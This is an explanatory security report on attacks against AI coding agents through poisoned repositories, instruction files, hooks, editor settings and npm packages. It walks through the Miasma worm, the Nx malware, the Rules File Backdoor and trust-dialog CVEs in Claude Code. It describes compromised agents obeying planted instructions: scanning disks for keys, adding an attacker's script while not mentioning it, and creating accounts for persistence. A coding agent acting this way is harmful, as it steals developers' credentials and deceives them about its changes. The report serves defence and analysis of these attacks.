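# Poisoned development environments and AI coding agents

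## What is a coding agent's development environment, and how is it poisoned?

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop to complete a software task. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Cursor all work this way. The agent's development environment is everything around the code that the agent reads or runs: repository files, editor settings, dependencies (the outside packages that a project builds on), build scripts, extensions and pipelines. An attacker poisons the environment by altering part of it so that the agent does the attacker's work, or so that other software on the same machine steals what the agent can access. In June 2026, GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories after the Miasma worm, a self-replicating program, planted malware aimed at coding agents, according to *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft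 GitHub repositories in supply chain attack* (Constantin, 2026).

### The agent loop

A coding agent consists of a model and a harness. The model only takes in and produces text. The harness is a program that supplies the model's input and carries out the actions specified in its output. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two work together in Codex. The harness first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working folder and the developer's request. The model receives the prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are integers that stand for pieces of text, and generates a reply. The reply is either a message to the developer, which ends the turn, or a tool call, such as one to list the files in a folder. The harness executes each tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One request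 from the developer can lead to hundreds of these rounds.

Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. A sentence that the model read in a file during the third round is therefore still in the prompt in the thirtieth, unless the conversation has grown so long that the harness has replaced it with a summary.

The harness normally runs under the developer's own user account. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists any command the developer could run in a terminal among the things the agent can use, including build tools, package managers, version control and system utilities. A permission system limits how the agent uses this access. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before it edits files or runs most commands. But developers who face such questions all day pay less attention to them, and Anthropic now starts interactive sessions in auto mode, where a second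 model reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones instead of asking the developer. Separately, a sandbox limits which files, network addresses and credentials a program can reach, whatever the model requests.

### An ordinary session on a cloned repository

Suppose a developer copies an unfamiliar open-source project from GitHub and asks Claude Code, a coding agent, to fix the project's failing tests.

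1. **Cloning.** Git, the version-control program, copies the repository to the developer's disk. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026), an analysis by a security vendor, treats this step as safe. The files are on the disk, but none of them has run.

2. **Opening the folder.** The editor reads the settings that came with the project. Some editors, VS Code among them, can start a task as soon as a folder opens, with no agent present. Workspace trust, the question whether the developer trusts the folder, is there to hold such settings back until someone has answered.

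3. **Starting the agent.** Claude Code shows its own workspace trust dialog in a folder that the developer has not yet trusted, as Anthropic explains in its security documentation. The project's settings may also define hooks, commands that the tool runs automatically at a set moment. Anthropic lists moments at the start and end of a session, at each request and around each tool call. A hook runs with the same environment variables as Claude Code itself, and developers often keep passwords and keys in those variables. The order of events matters a good deal here. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, cite a 2025 flaw in Claude Code through which a project's configuration file could trigger code before the trust dialog appeared.

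4. **Loading context.** Before the developer types anything, the harness has already put several texts in front of the model. Anthropic's *Context window* names the project's instruction file (a text file such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md that the agent loads as standing guidance), notes that the agent saved in earlier sessions, the names of tools from connected services, and short descriptions of skills, which are packaged instructions for particular jobs.

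5. **Working.** The agent runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant source files, opens them, edits them and runs the tests again. Further rules load when the agent touches the files they apply to, and a hook may fire after each edit. Running the tests means executing code that the project's authors wrote. If a package is missing, the agent may install it, and then a further group of strangers has code on the machine.

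6. **Looking outside.** The agent may open the bug report that describes the failure, or search the web. For most web pages Claude Code has a separate model call read the page and hands the main model only that call's answer. Bug reports can hold more than a person sees: Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, point out that GitHub never displays certain comments in an issue's raw text, while most agents receive the raw text in full.

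7. **Finishing.** If the developer asks, the agent commits the change and pushes it to GitHub, using the developer's credentials.

At every step after cloning, some program is running with access to the developer's secrets. A working machine commonly holds SSH keys (which open other computers), keys for cloud services, access tokens for GitHub and package registries, and the agent's own login. Claude Code stores its keys in the macOS Keychain where it can, and on Linux in a file that only the owner's account may read. Other users of the computer can't read that file, but a hook or test script can, because it runs as the owner. According to the May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, the sandbox for Claude Code's shell commands by default let them write only to the project folder but read nearly everything on the computer, and relied on network limits to stop them from sending out what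 they read.

### Three routes

An attacker can enter this session through planted instructions, automatic commands or altered software.

Planted instructions are text that the model takes as guidance. They may be in an instruction file, a README, a code comment, an issue, or even a filename. Liu and colleagues stress that the text need not contain any malicious code and can read like a routine project requirement. The attack does not always work, since the model may follow the text, ignore it or warn the developer. But an agent that follows the text can adapt to the machine it runs on, so the attacker does not have to know how the machine is laid out. When a planted instruction in Liu and colleagues' experiments called for cloud credentials, the agent began by scanning the whole disk, found this slow, and narrowed the search to the home directory.

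A hook or an editor task runs automatically because a settings file lists it. The model doesn't check the command first, so a more careful model gives no protection. *Your agents answer to Hades* (Fogel, 2026) describes a successor of Miasma whose planted hooks in several cases ran when a session started or a folder opened, without any prompt and with the developer's full permissions. In such cases, the developer wrongly trusted a small configuration file that few people think of as a program.

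In one form of poisoning, someone alters a package, extension or tool before it reaches the developer. The agent may do nothing wrong and still install an altered library because the project needs it. Reading the project's own source won't reveal the change, because it was made elsewhere. Provenance, a verifiable record of the source, build system and steps that produced a piece of software, is a defence aimed mainly at this form of poisoning.

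Real attacks combine these routes. SafeDep found all of them in the Miasma campaign, which used instruction text for one coding tool, automatic commands for others, and altered packages in npm, the JavaScript package registry. One route can also open another. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) describes a flaw in GitHub Copilot where planted text could lead the agent to change the editor's settings so that later commands ran without approval. Microsoft fixed it in August 2025 by requiring the user to explicitly turn on automatic approval.

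### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form becomes part of a database command. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that a model reads while working, and the model may follow them as if its user had given them. This form goes back to a 2023 paper by Kai Greshake and colleagues, which Maloyan and Namiot credit in their survey. The victim of a prompt injection attack is usually the user. Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which the user tries to get forbidden output from the model.

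When a coding agent makes a mistake that would have led a chatbot to give a wrong or embarrassing answer, the agent runs a command before the user can read and reject it.

Poisoning works because the agent loop joins the developer's request, the instruction file, the source code and the error messages into one sequence of tokens (Willison, 2025, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*). Programmers dealt with SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but in the ordinary agent loop the model has no separate input for data.

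Harnesses label the parts of a prompt. In Codex, each item has one of four roles, in descending order of priority: system, developer, user or assistant. But the model has only learned in training to give weight to these roles, and nothing else in the program enforces the ranking when the model chooses its next action. The labels are also coarse. Bolin notes that Codex collects standing instructions from several sources and inserts them with the user role. One of these sources is an AGENTS.md file in the repository, so its text has the same priority as the request the user typed.

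Model developers have tried to strengthen the ranking by training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which puts system prompts first, user instructions second and outside content last. Maloyan and Namiot judge that this reduces attacks without eliminating them. Coding agents face a further difficulty that better labels would not remove, because they have to act on text from the repository to be useful. They should follow the build steps in a README, respect the conventions in an instruction file and respond to an error message that names a missing package. An agent therefore cannot ignore every instruction it finds in content. It has to judge whether each one serves the developer's purpose, and an attacker can write one that appears to.

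Vendors sell filters that they say catch 95% of attacks. Willison considers 95% a failing grade in security because there are endless ways to word malicious instructions, and an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. Liu and colleagues call the problem architectural and expect filters to stay fragile until assistants can structurally separate trusted instructions from untrusted data.

Willison suggests looking at what an agent could do if it were fooled. He uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. If an agent has all three, anyone who controls some of the text it reads can make it steal private data. Removing any one of the three prevents this. One of his examples is a connector that let agents use GitHub through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking models to outside tools.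 That connector alone could read public issues filed by an attacker, read private repositories, and create pull requests (proposed changes) that made the private data public.

The session on the cloned repository has the full trifecta. The credentials and any private code are the private data, the repository is the untrusted content, and a network request or a push to GitHub can send the data out. The test covers only theft, so it misses the risk that an agent with no network connection can still write a hidden weakness into code that the developer later publishes. It also covers only attacks that work through what the model reads, and a malicious hook or package can steal data without the model if it has access to the secrets and a network connection.

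### Who can poison what

Maloyan and Namiot rank attackers by sophistication, from people who can post content, to publishers of tools, to those who can intercept network traffic. For a development environment, it is more informative to rank attacks by how much access to the project they require.

Anyone with an account can open an issue on a public GitHub project or comment on one. An attacker can use this only to plant instructions, but the agents that read them are valuable targets. Projects now use agents to sort issues, review proposed changes and work inside the build pipeline (often called CI), which automatically builds, tests and releases software when something happens in a repository. According to Nakibly and Babo, these agents often hold access tokens that can write to the repository, or can reach the pipeline's secrets. Such attacks remain rare, at about one in 3.3 million of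 the items the two researchers examined.

A contributor can propose changes to the files themselves, including instruction files, settings and build scripts. This lets an attacker also plant commands that run automatically. The changes take effect once a maintainer merges them, or earlier if a maintainer's agent opens the proposed branch to review it. Human review is the main obstacle, but SafeDep observes that most review workflows ignore the folders where coding tools keep their settings.

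An attacker who steals a maintainer's access token can skip review and commit directly to the project under a trusted name. Everyone who later clones the project gets the attacker's changes. In one Miasma case, the token belonged to a Microsoft contributor, and the attacker backdated the commit to 2020 to make it less conspicuous. If the stolen account can also publish packages, the attacker can release altered versions of them too.

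An attacker who owns a package, extension or skill doesn't need access to the victim's project, because they control code that runs, or instructions that a model follows, on every machine that installs it. Taking over a popular package is hard. An attacker can easily publish a new one instead, but getting people to install it is difficult. Liu and colleagues note that publishing an agent skill takes only a text file and a week-old GitHub account, with no security review.

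Poisoned issues and poisoned READMEs also have different victims. A poisoned issue puts the project itself at risk, because outsiders write issues and the maintainers' agents read them. A poisoned README harms the project's users, whose agents read what the maintainers wrote. Rules that protect a project from outsiders therefore do little for a developer who has just cloned a project with a poisoned README.

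### What attackers gain

Credential theft is the most direct result. Credentials are small, easy to send out and useful elsewhere, and their owner may not notice the theft. In experiments with Cursor and GitHub Copilot, Liu and colleagues saw compromised agents search the disk for cloud credentials and SSH keys. The agents also created new user accounts, changed login settings and scheduled commands to run later, all of which can give an attacker a way back in after the session ends.

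Altered code takes longer to detect. An agent influenced by an attacker can add a back door or a deliberate weakness, and the developer may approve it as part of a larger change. Removing the agent's terminal access does not prevent this. Liu and colleagues found that attacks could still succeed by placing malicious calls in source files, which developers then ran themselves during normal work.

Either result can spread to other projects. Altered code reaches anyone who depends on the software. Malware can use a stolen access token with write permission to commit the same files to every repository the token can access, and may then steal more tokens from each developer who opens one of those repositories.

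## How do instruction files and editor settings steer an agent?

The Miasma worm plants instruction files and settings files in the repositories it reaches. A model might not follow the planted instructions, but the harness or editor runs the commands in the settings files without the model's involvement.

### When agents load instruction files

Teams write instruction files so that every developer's agent follows the same coding standards and has instructions for building and testing the project. Agents load these files automatically, though at slightly different times. Codex and Claude Code load them before work begins. Codex reads AGENTS.md files from the project's top folder down to the working folder, and Gemini CLI, Google's terminal agent, does much the same with GEMINI.md files. GitHub Copilot attaches a repository's instruction file to chat requests about that repository. In Cursor,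 whoever writes a rule decides whether it applies always or only to certain files. An always-applied rule enters every conversation in the project, according to SafeDep's *Configuration Files That Run Code*.

None of these files officially outranks the developer. Codex gives AGENTS.md the same role as the typed request, and the published AGENTS.md convention gives precedence to the user's explicit requests. But precedence only matters when instructions conflict, and an attacker rarely needs them to. If the developer asks for a web page and the instruction file requires a certain script on every page, the model can follow both.

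A planted instruction file also lasts longer than a planted web page or bug report, which affects only the agents that happen to read it. The file reaches every agent session of everyone who works on the project, and people who copy the project to start their own usually copy the file too.

### The Rules File Backdoor

*New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) demonstrated an attack of this kind that a human reviewer could not see. Karliner's company, Pillar Security, called it the Rules File Backdoor. It relies on Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character in computer text. Some Unicode characters are invisible, such as those that set the direction of Arabic or Hebrew text or join several emoji into one. An editor displays nothing for them, but the model receives them with the rest of the file and can read a message encoded in them.

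In the demonstration, Cursor loaded a rule file that looked like ordinary advice on writing HTML. When the developer asked for a simple HTML page, the agent wrote it and added a script from a site the attacker controlled. The agent didn't mention the script in its reply, because the hidden text included an instruction not to. The hidden text also described the script as a security requirement, to make the model less likely to refuse. Karliner showed the same attack working in GitHub Copilot.

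These were single demonstrations, so they don't establish a success rate, though Liu and colleagues later found that planted rules often work in both tools. The script was visible in the finished page, so a developer who read the generated code closely could have caught it, even without being able to see the instruction that produced it.

Karliner also found that the hidden characters did not show up when a maintainer reviewed a proposed change on GitHub. This matters because developers share rule files in public collections, whose maintainers accept contributions from strangers.

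Both vendors initially treated the reported risk as the user's responsibility rather than a flaw in their products. Cursor took this position on 6 March 2025 and kept it after Pillar sent a fuller demonstration. GitHub replied on 12 March that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions. On 1 May, however, GitHub began displaying a warning on its website when a file contains hidden Unicode text. The warning helps people who review the file there, but it does not change what an agent reads from a developer's disk.

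Attackers can also do without invisible text, because reviewers pay little attention to these files. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) observe in *Caught in the Hook* that developers think of project configuration as metadata and rarely examine it as carefully as application code. The Cursor rule that Miasma planted was in plain English and described the malware as a setup step the project needed.

### Settings that run commands

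Hooks exist because models don't always follow instructions. If a team asks a model to format code after every edit, it will sometimes fail to. A hook makes the harness format the code every time. An attacker who adds a malicious hook gets the same reliability.

Miasma used hooks that run at the start of a session. Fogel explains that in Claude Code these hooks also run when a developer resumes or clears a session, or when the harness condenses a long conversation. The normal approval process for the agent's actions doesn't cover them. Their output goes into the model's context, so a hook can plant instructions as well as run a command. Fogel considers planting instructions less dependable than running a command, because text that imitates a system message can trigger the model's defences against prompt injection.

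VS Code's folder-open tasks, meant for routine jobs such as starting a compiler, give an attacker the same reliability without any agent.

Tool-server registrations are less obvious. Under the Model Context Protocol, an agent gets additional tools from a server, which is often a program on the developer's own machine. A project can include a file that lists the servers it uses and the command that starts each one. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* (2026) demonstrates that such a server runs with the developer's full permissions and can read keys or the source code of unrelated projects as soon as it starts, before the model has called any of its tools.

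Auto-approval options remove an approval prompt that the developer would otherwise have to answer, but they don't run anything themselves. The version of Claude Code that Adversa AI tested let a project's settings approve the project's own tool servers and pre-approve particular tool calls. The model still had to decide to make a pre-approved call, so an attacker had to persuade it. Hooks, folder-open tasks and tool servers need no persuasion, because the harness or editor starts the command itself.

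### What the trust question covers

Workspace trust is the main safeguard against these settings. VS Code opens an unfamiliar folder in Restricted Mode, which blocks tasks until the developer trusts the folder. Claude Code and Gemini CLI prompt the developer to decide whether to trust a folder when a session first starts there.

A trust prompt's usefulness depends on the information it includes. Adversa AI compared Claude Code, Gemini CLI and the command-line versions of Cursor and Copilot in spring 2026. All four started the project's tool servers once the developer accepted, and all four preselected acceptance, so pressing Enter was enough. Gemini CLI listed the servers by name. Cursor mentioned servers but did not list them. Claude Code and Copilot asked only whether the developer trusted the folder.

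Claude Code's folder-trust dialog was once more explicit. In July 2025 Donenfeld and Vanunu reported to Anthropic that a hook ran as soon as the developer accepted the dialog, although the dialog's wording suggested that commands would need separate permission. Anthropic completed its fix, a clearer warning, on 26 August 2025. The dialog later let developers trust a folder while leaving its tool servers off. According to Adversa AI, version 2.1 replaced this dialog with a short, general question that mentioned neither the servers nor their commands.

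Anthropic declined to treat this as a vulnerability, arguing that a developer who trusts a folder consents to the project's whole configuration. Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic may draw the boundary there but argues that the consent is not informed. It also says Claude Code handled risky settings inconsistently. Claude Code ignored several of them when they came from a project, and showed a red warning, with refusal preselected, if a project tried to switch off permission checks. But it showed no such warning when a project approved its own tool servers, even though those servers could run any program. Anthropic's documentation from November 2026 describes a separate approval prompt for a project's tool servers, which does not appear in some kinds of session.

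Administrators can restrict Claude Code to hooks they have approved. This blocks any hook in a cloned repository, so organisations don't have to depend on the dialog.

### Commands that ran before the question appeared

A trust question offers no protection if the project's code runs before the developer answers it. Researchers found several such flaws in Claude Code. Two of the best documented are listed in CVE, a public catalogue of security vulnerabilities, as CVE-2025-59536 and CVE-2025-65099.

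The first flaw concerned tool servers. After Anthropic improved its warning, Donenfeld and Vanunu looked for a way to run a command without the developer's consent. They found that a project's settings could approve the project's own servers, and that Claude Code acted on this approval at startup. In their test, the server's command opened a calculator on top of the trust dialog before the user had answered it. Anthropic fixed the flaw on 22 September 2025 by preventing tool servers from starting before the user's approval, regardless of the project's settings. NVD's *CVE-2025-59536 Detail*, the US government's entry on the flaw, lists Claude Code versions before 1.0.111 as vulnerable.

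Miasma used hooks as Anthropic designed them rather than exploiting CVE-2025-59536, although SafeDep cites that identifier in connection with the worm's hooks. The hook problem had its own advisory, and Anthropic had fixed CVE-2025-59536 more than eight months before the worm reached Microsoft.

The second flaw could let code run when Claude Code checked the version of Yarn, a JavaScript package manager, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025). Yarn reads configuration from the current folder before reporting its version, and that configuration can load plugins, which are code. The check could therefore run a program from a project that the developer had not yet trusted. According to MITRE's *Claude Code vulnerable to command execution prior to startup trust dialog* (2025), the flaw affects only machines with Yarn 3.0 or later. Claude Code version 1.0.39 fixed it. A November 2025 assessment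 in the same record lists no known exploitation.

Sonar's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* describes a similar case with Git. A folder's local Git configuration can name the program that checks commit signatures, and starting Claude Code in the folder ran that program before the dialog appeared. Cloning a repository does not copy this configuration, so an attacker would have to deliver the folder another way, for example as an archive.

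Donenfeld and Vanunu also found a flaw that leaked the developer's API key without running a command. A project could change the address where Claude Code sent its model requests. Claude Code sent requests to that address before the developer had answered the trust question, and each request included the key. Since December 2025, Claude Code has waited for the answer before sending any requests.

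In each case, Claude Code did routine preparation before the developer had answered, and the project's files could influence that preparation. Anthropic fixed each flaw as researchers reported it. Adversa AI argues that Anthropic should instead review every setting a project can supply. It cites another bug, fixed in March 2026, that let a project's settings skip the trust dialog entirely.

### Approval that outlives the file

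The second weakness needs no bug. Developers trust a folder once, but the files in it keep changing.

Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* illustrates this with an open-source maintainer who starts Claude Code in the project's folder and trusts the folder, which is reasonable because the maintainer wrote the code. Months later, strangers submit changes for review. If the maintainer downloads a change that contains a new hook and starts a session in the same folder, the earlier approval applies to the stranger's command.

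The same thing happens when a developer pulls a colleague's latest work after an attacker has stolen the colleague's access token. Fogel thinks the developer's original decision to trust an internal project was sound, and that the mistake was assuming that everything committed under a colleague's name came from that colleague.

One remedy is to tie approval to the file's content. Gemini CLI warns the developer again if a hook's command changes. Codex records a hash of each hook file when the developer first trusts it, so it can detect later changes. Claude Code did neither when SafeDep examined it in 2026. Since version 2.1.0 it had also run session-start hooks without printing anything, so a developer would not have noticed a new one. But teams also change their settings for good reasons, and developers who often see the warning will start to dismiss it.

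### IDEsaster: when the agent writes the settings

In the attacks described so far, the attacker had to get a settings file into the repository. In December 2025, the security researcher Ari Marzouk published more than 30 vulnerabilities, under the name IDEsaster, in which the agent creates or edits the file itself. They affected many popular AI coding tools, including Cursor and GitHub Copilot.

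The attacks begin with planted text that leads the agent to do something it is allowed to do without asking the user, such as editing a file in the project. An older feature of the editor then acts on the edit. If the agent changes a setting that specifies which program the editor uses, the editor may run a program the attacker chose. In other cases, the agent writes a web address containing stolen data into a file, and the editor leaks the data by automatically fetching that address.

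Editors had these features long before they had agents, when a settings file normally changed only because the developer changed it. That is no longer true when an agent edits files in response to text from strangers. The Copilot flaw that Microsoft fixed in August 2025 worked this way. In CVE-2026-25725, even code inside Claude Code's sandbox could write a settings file that took effect outside the sandbox.

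Defenders need to protect instruction files and settings files together. If an agent can write to its own settings without approval, an attacker can use one successful prompt injection to add a command that runs in every later session.

### The Miasma repository wave

The Miasma campaign of June 2026 used both instruction files and editor settings on a large scale. In 49 seconds on the night of 3 June, an automated program pushed the same commit to five repositories belonging to Ionut-Cristian Florescu, a developer in Bucharest. The best known of them, a data table for web applications, had about 1,225 stars on GitHub.

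In *The Bot That Never Was*, Florescu (2026) analyzed the commit, which was labeled as a dependency update and listed GitHub's own automation as its author. Anyone who can push to a repository can put any name in the author field, and the commit had no signature to verify the author. A marker in the commit message prevented GitHub from starting the build pipeline, so no pipeline run drew attention to the change. The commit contained a 4.3-megabyte program that steals credentials, and the other files it added or changed were there to start that program.

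Florescu used two-factor authentication, which protects the sign-in page but does not stop someone who holds a valid access token. GitHub's logs later showed that the attacker had used a token created in January for GitHub's command-line tool, according to SafeDep's *Miasma Worm*. SafeDep thinks the attacker probably stole it through a compromised package. Florescu had wiped both his laptops in May, but the token still worked.

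Two days later the worm reached Microsoft. Kurmi (2026), in *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again*, traces the attack to a contributor's account that the attackers had already used on 19 May to publish malicious versions of durabletask, a Microsoft package for Python. On 5 June the same account pushed a commit to Azure/durabletask, a source repository for the same family of software. Kurmi could not establish how the attacker managed this. Microsoft may not have fully replaced the contributor's credentials after the first attack, the worm may have stolen new ones, or the attacker may have had someone else's token and only forged the contributor's name.

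The message of this commit, which the attacker had backdated to 2020, described a change to the code, but the commit added five files and changed no existing source file. One of the five files was the credential stealer, and the other four were for different tools:

| Tool | Planted file | When it took effect | What had to happen first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Settings with a hook | At the start of a session | The developer trusts the folder |
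| Gemini CLI | Settings with a hook | At the start of a session | The developer trusts the folder |
| Cursor | Always-applied rule | When the rule enters a conversation | The model decides to follow it |
| VS Code | Task | When the folder opens | The developer trusts the folder |

*Miasma worm targets Microsoft, compromises 73 GitHub repositories* (Pires, Zi and colleagues, 2026) independently describes the same backdated commit, with its hooks for Claude and Gemini and its VS Code task.

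The stealer looked for GitHub tokens, which let the worm spread further, as well as cloud credentials, package-registry tokens and password manager contents. The campaign also published malicious packages, some with valid attestations, but developers could fall victim to the repository wave without installing one.

On the afternoon of 5 June, GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories in 105 seconds. Of these, 49 belonged to the Azure organisation, 13 to Azure-Samples, 10 to microsoft and one to MicrosoftDocs. Kurmi infers from the speed that an automated system disabled them. One of the repositories contained the official component for deploying Azure Functions, Microsoft's service for running small programs in the cloud. Build pipelines around the world download that component from GitHub each time they run, so they began to fail.

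### Which repositories were infected?

GitHub disabled 73 repositories, but many reports treated that as the number the worm had infected. Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* (2026), for example, describes all 73 as compromised. The same article quotes a Microsoft spokesperson, who said the company had temporarily removed some repositories while it investigated "potential malicious content" and had restored all of them after review. In that statement, the spokesperson did not say that each one contained malware.

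The list of 73 came from OpenSourceMalware's *Miasma Blight Reaches Microsoft*, which at the time called the connection to the worm circumstantial. HaystackID, a data and legal services company, also concluded in June that the public record did not show that the disabled repositories carried the program aimed at coding agents.

There is good evidence that at least two of the 73 Microsoft repositories were infected. SafeDep searched GitHub for the planted settings and found them in Azure/durabletask and in Azure-Samples/llm-fine-tuning, a collection of examples for training language models. It is not publicly known whether the other 71 were infected. SafeDep could have missed some, because GitHub's search covers only a repository's default branch and the worm often hid its files on other branches.

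Most of the known victims were much smaller than Microsoft. SafeDep's 5 June list contained 123 repositories, most of them outside the company. When SafeDep checked them again on 11 June, 86 still carried the malware, 21 were clean, and 16 were no longer public. Newly discovered cases brought the number of live infections back to 123, across 56 accounts. They included a bank's website and the coursework of students at the University of Chile. In nearly all of the 808 malicious commits that SafeDep catalogued, the attacker had forged the real maintainer's name, so looking for an unfamiliar author would not have exposed them.

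These figures count repositories, so they don't show how many developers lost credentials by opening one. The same campaign was also stealing credentials through packages at the time.

### Did a trust prompt stand in the way?

SafeDep first wrote that opening an infected project in VS Code or Claude Code ran the malware with no further interaction, and Fogel wrote that several of the hooks fired without a prompt. After studying the configuration files, SafeDep corrected this and wrote that the attack did not bypass the prompts.

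Anthropic's documentation supports the later account. The version online on 8 June 2026, three days after the attack on Microsoft, states that Claude Code requires trust verification the first time it runs in a codebase. A developer who cloned an infected repository into a new folder and started an ordinary session would have seen the trust prompt before the hook ran. VS Code's Restricted Mode also blocked the folder-open task. In Cursor, the planted rule worked only if the model ran the program.

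The prompt did not appear in two situations. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code skips trust verification when it runs non-interactively, as it commonly does in automated jobs. Developers who had already trusted the folder also saw no new prompt after pulling the malicious commit. The prompt therefore gave the least protection to a project's regular contributors, who were the most likely to have tokens that could spread the worm.

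## How do dependencies, build scripts and extensions reach the agent?

A trust prompt applies to one folder, but much of the code that runs during a coding session comes from outside it, from packages the project depends on or from extensions and plugins that developers add to their editors and agents.

### How installing a package runs code

Installing a package can run a program as well as copy files. An npm package can include a post-install script, which starts as soon as the package is on the disk. Package authors use these scripts for legitimate tasks, such as compiling part of a package for the user's type of computer. The script runs with the permissions of whoever started the installation, so on a developer's machine it can read the same keys and tokens that a hook can. JFrog's *Nx Supply Chain Attack Targets AI Tool Users* (2025) calls these scripts a classic mechanism for running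 malicious code.

Most packages depend on other packages, and npm installs those too. The developer may never have heard of the people who wrote them.

Users can turn off install scripts, which removes an attacker's earliest opportunity to run code. But the package's code still runs later, when a build script, a test or the finished program uses it.

### Why agents meet this more often than people

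When a build fails because a package is missing, an agent with permission to run commands can install the package, rerun the build and go on to the next error within seconds, whereas a person might first look the package up, check who publishes it or ask a colleague. The agent may do this several times in one session, and the developer may look only at the final result.

Agents also choose packages themselves when a developer asks for a feature without naming a library. Tencent (2026) calls the resulting risk "ghost dependencies" and found it throughout real work with coding agents. An attacker can study which packages a model tends to pick for a given kind of task, then poison one or exploit a known flaw in it. Tencent proposes a hook that checks the agent's choice before the command runs. Tencent distributes the hook as a plugin for its own coding tool, so it has a commercial interest in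 the problem.

### How attackers stole Nx's publishing token

In August 2025 an attacker used a post-install script to target users of Nx, a program for building and testing large JavaScript projects. Nx's developers say it is installed about 6 million times a week.

*S1ngularity*, Nx's own post-mortem by Strumpflohner, traces the attack to a job in Nx's build pipeline that checked pull request titles. The job inserted each title into a command without cleaning it, so it would run any commands a title contained. GitHub normally restricts what a pipeline job can do when a stranger proposes a change, but this job used a trigger that bypasses those restrictions and runs the job with the project's own permissions.

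Two other settings made the flaw much more serious. Nx's repository still had GitHub's old default, which let pipeline jobs write to the repository. GitHub had made read-only access the default for new repositories in February 2023 but had not changed existing ones. Nx's developers had also allowed the publishing job to be started by hand, which also let any program with sufficient permissions start it.

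The attacker opened a pull request with a malicious title and obtained a GitHub token with write access. The attacker used this token to create a branch with an altered build script and start the publishing job there. That job had access to Nx's npm token, a stored credential for releasing packages, and the altered script sent the npm token to the attacker. The attacker also deleted branches and pipeline records to hide the theft.

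*s1ngularity* (Kurmi, 2025) explains that Nx's developers had already removed the vulnerable job from the main branch, almost as soon as they learned it could be dangerous. But GitHub runs the version of the job on whichever branch the pull request targets, and the attacker probably chose an old branch that still had it. The developers had also believed that the job could not expose secrets because it had no access to them, not realising that it could start another job that did.

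### What the Nx malware did with local agents

The script in the malicious versions ran on macOS and Linux but exited immediately on Windows. It collected environment variables, SSH keys, cryptocurrency wallets and access tokens for GitHub and npm. It then used the victim's GitHub token to create a public repository in the victim's account and uploaded the stolen data there. It also changed the victim's terminal settings so that every new terminal window tried to shut the computer down.

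The script also looked for three command-line agents: Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. If it found any, it started them with permission prompts turned off and instructed them in plain English to search the disk for wallets, keys and similar files and write their locations to a list. Kurmi describes this as one of the first documented cases of malware using developers' AI assistants in this way.

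Defences against prompt injection were of little use here because the malware started the agent itself. The model received the malware's instructions as the user's request, so training it to rank its user above outside content didn't help. The agents' permission prompts, which are meant to catch an agent's mistakes, didn't stop the malware either, because any program running under the developer's account can start the agent without them.

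The attack would probably have done great damage even without the agents, because the script collected the GitHub and npm tokens with ordinary code. The agents' task was to find more files. A model can work out where secrets are stored on an unfamiliar machine, as the compromised agents did in Liu and colleagues' experiments, so the attacker had to program less of the search. Strumpflohner and JFrog both write that the malware attempted to use the agents, but neither reports how often an agent complied.

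### How long the packages were available, and whom they reached

Accounts of the attack give different durations. According to Strumpflohner, the malicious packages were available for four hours, while Kurmi puts the attack at about five hours and 20 minutes. Kurmi's timeline explains most of the difference:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 August, 22:32 | The attacker publishes the first malicious version |
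| 27 August, 00:30 | A user alerts the Nx team on GitHub |
| 02:44 | npm removes the malicious versions of the main package |
| 03:52 | Nx revokes the compromised account's access |
| 09:05 | GitHub hides the repositories that contain stolen data |
| 10:20 | npm removes malicious versions of other Nx packages |

The last entry conflicts with Strumpflohner's statement that npm had removed everything after four hours. Some of the less popular packages remained available for much of the night, according to Kurmi's timeline.

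TAG Security's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack Leading to Credentials Leak* reports more than 1,400 public repositories with stolen data and an overall impact of more than 20,000 files. The number of repositories roughly indicates how many GitHub accounts were affected, because the malware created each repository with a victim's token. It excludes infected machines where the malware found no GitHub token, because the malware could not upload anything from them. The number also doesn't show how many people obtained the credentials, because the repositories were public for hours and anyone who knew the name to search for could copy their contents.

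Some victims had not chosen to install or update Nx. Nx Console, the project's VS Code extension, checked for the latest version of Nx at startup, and versions 18.63 to 18.65 of the extension did this by downloading and running the newest package. Opening the editor during the attack was therefore enough to run the malware. Nx fixed the extension in version 18.66.0. Claude Code's Yarn check also ran code just to find a version number.

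A second wave began on 28 August. Attackers used the stolen GitHub tokens to make organisations' private repositories public, and copied some into other compromised accounts. The attack continued after the malicious packages were stopped because the attackers already had the tokens. Kurmi singles out the tokens of GitHub's command-line tool, which remain valid for an unusually long time.

### What Nx changed

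The attacker published the malicious versions directly to npm rather than through Nx's pipeline, so they had no provenance. Strumpflohner writes that the team recognised them by their missing provenance. But npm did not require provenance, so users' machines installed the packages anyway.

Strumpflohner writes that Nx made one critical mistake in letting anyone who gained access to its repository publish to npm. Nx has since replaced its stored npm token with trusted publishing, which gives the pipeline a short-lived identity for each release. Trusted publishing alone would not stop an attacker who could start the publishing job, so a team member must now also approve each release with two-factor authentication. Every outside contributor needs approval before the pipeline runs on their changes. Nx and Nx Console also check the provenance of the latest version of Nx before running it.

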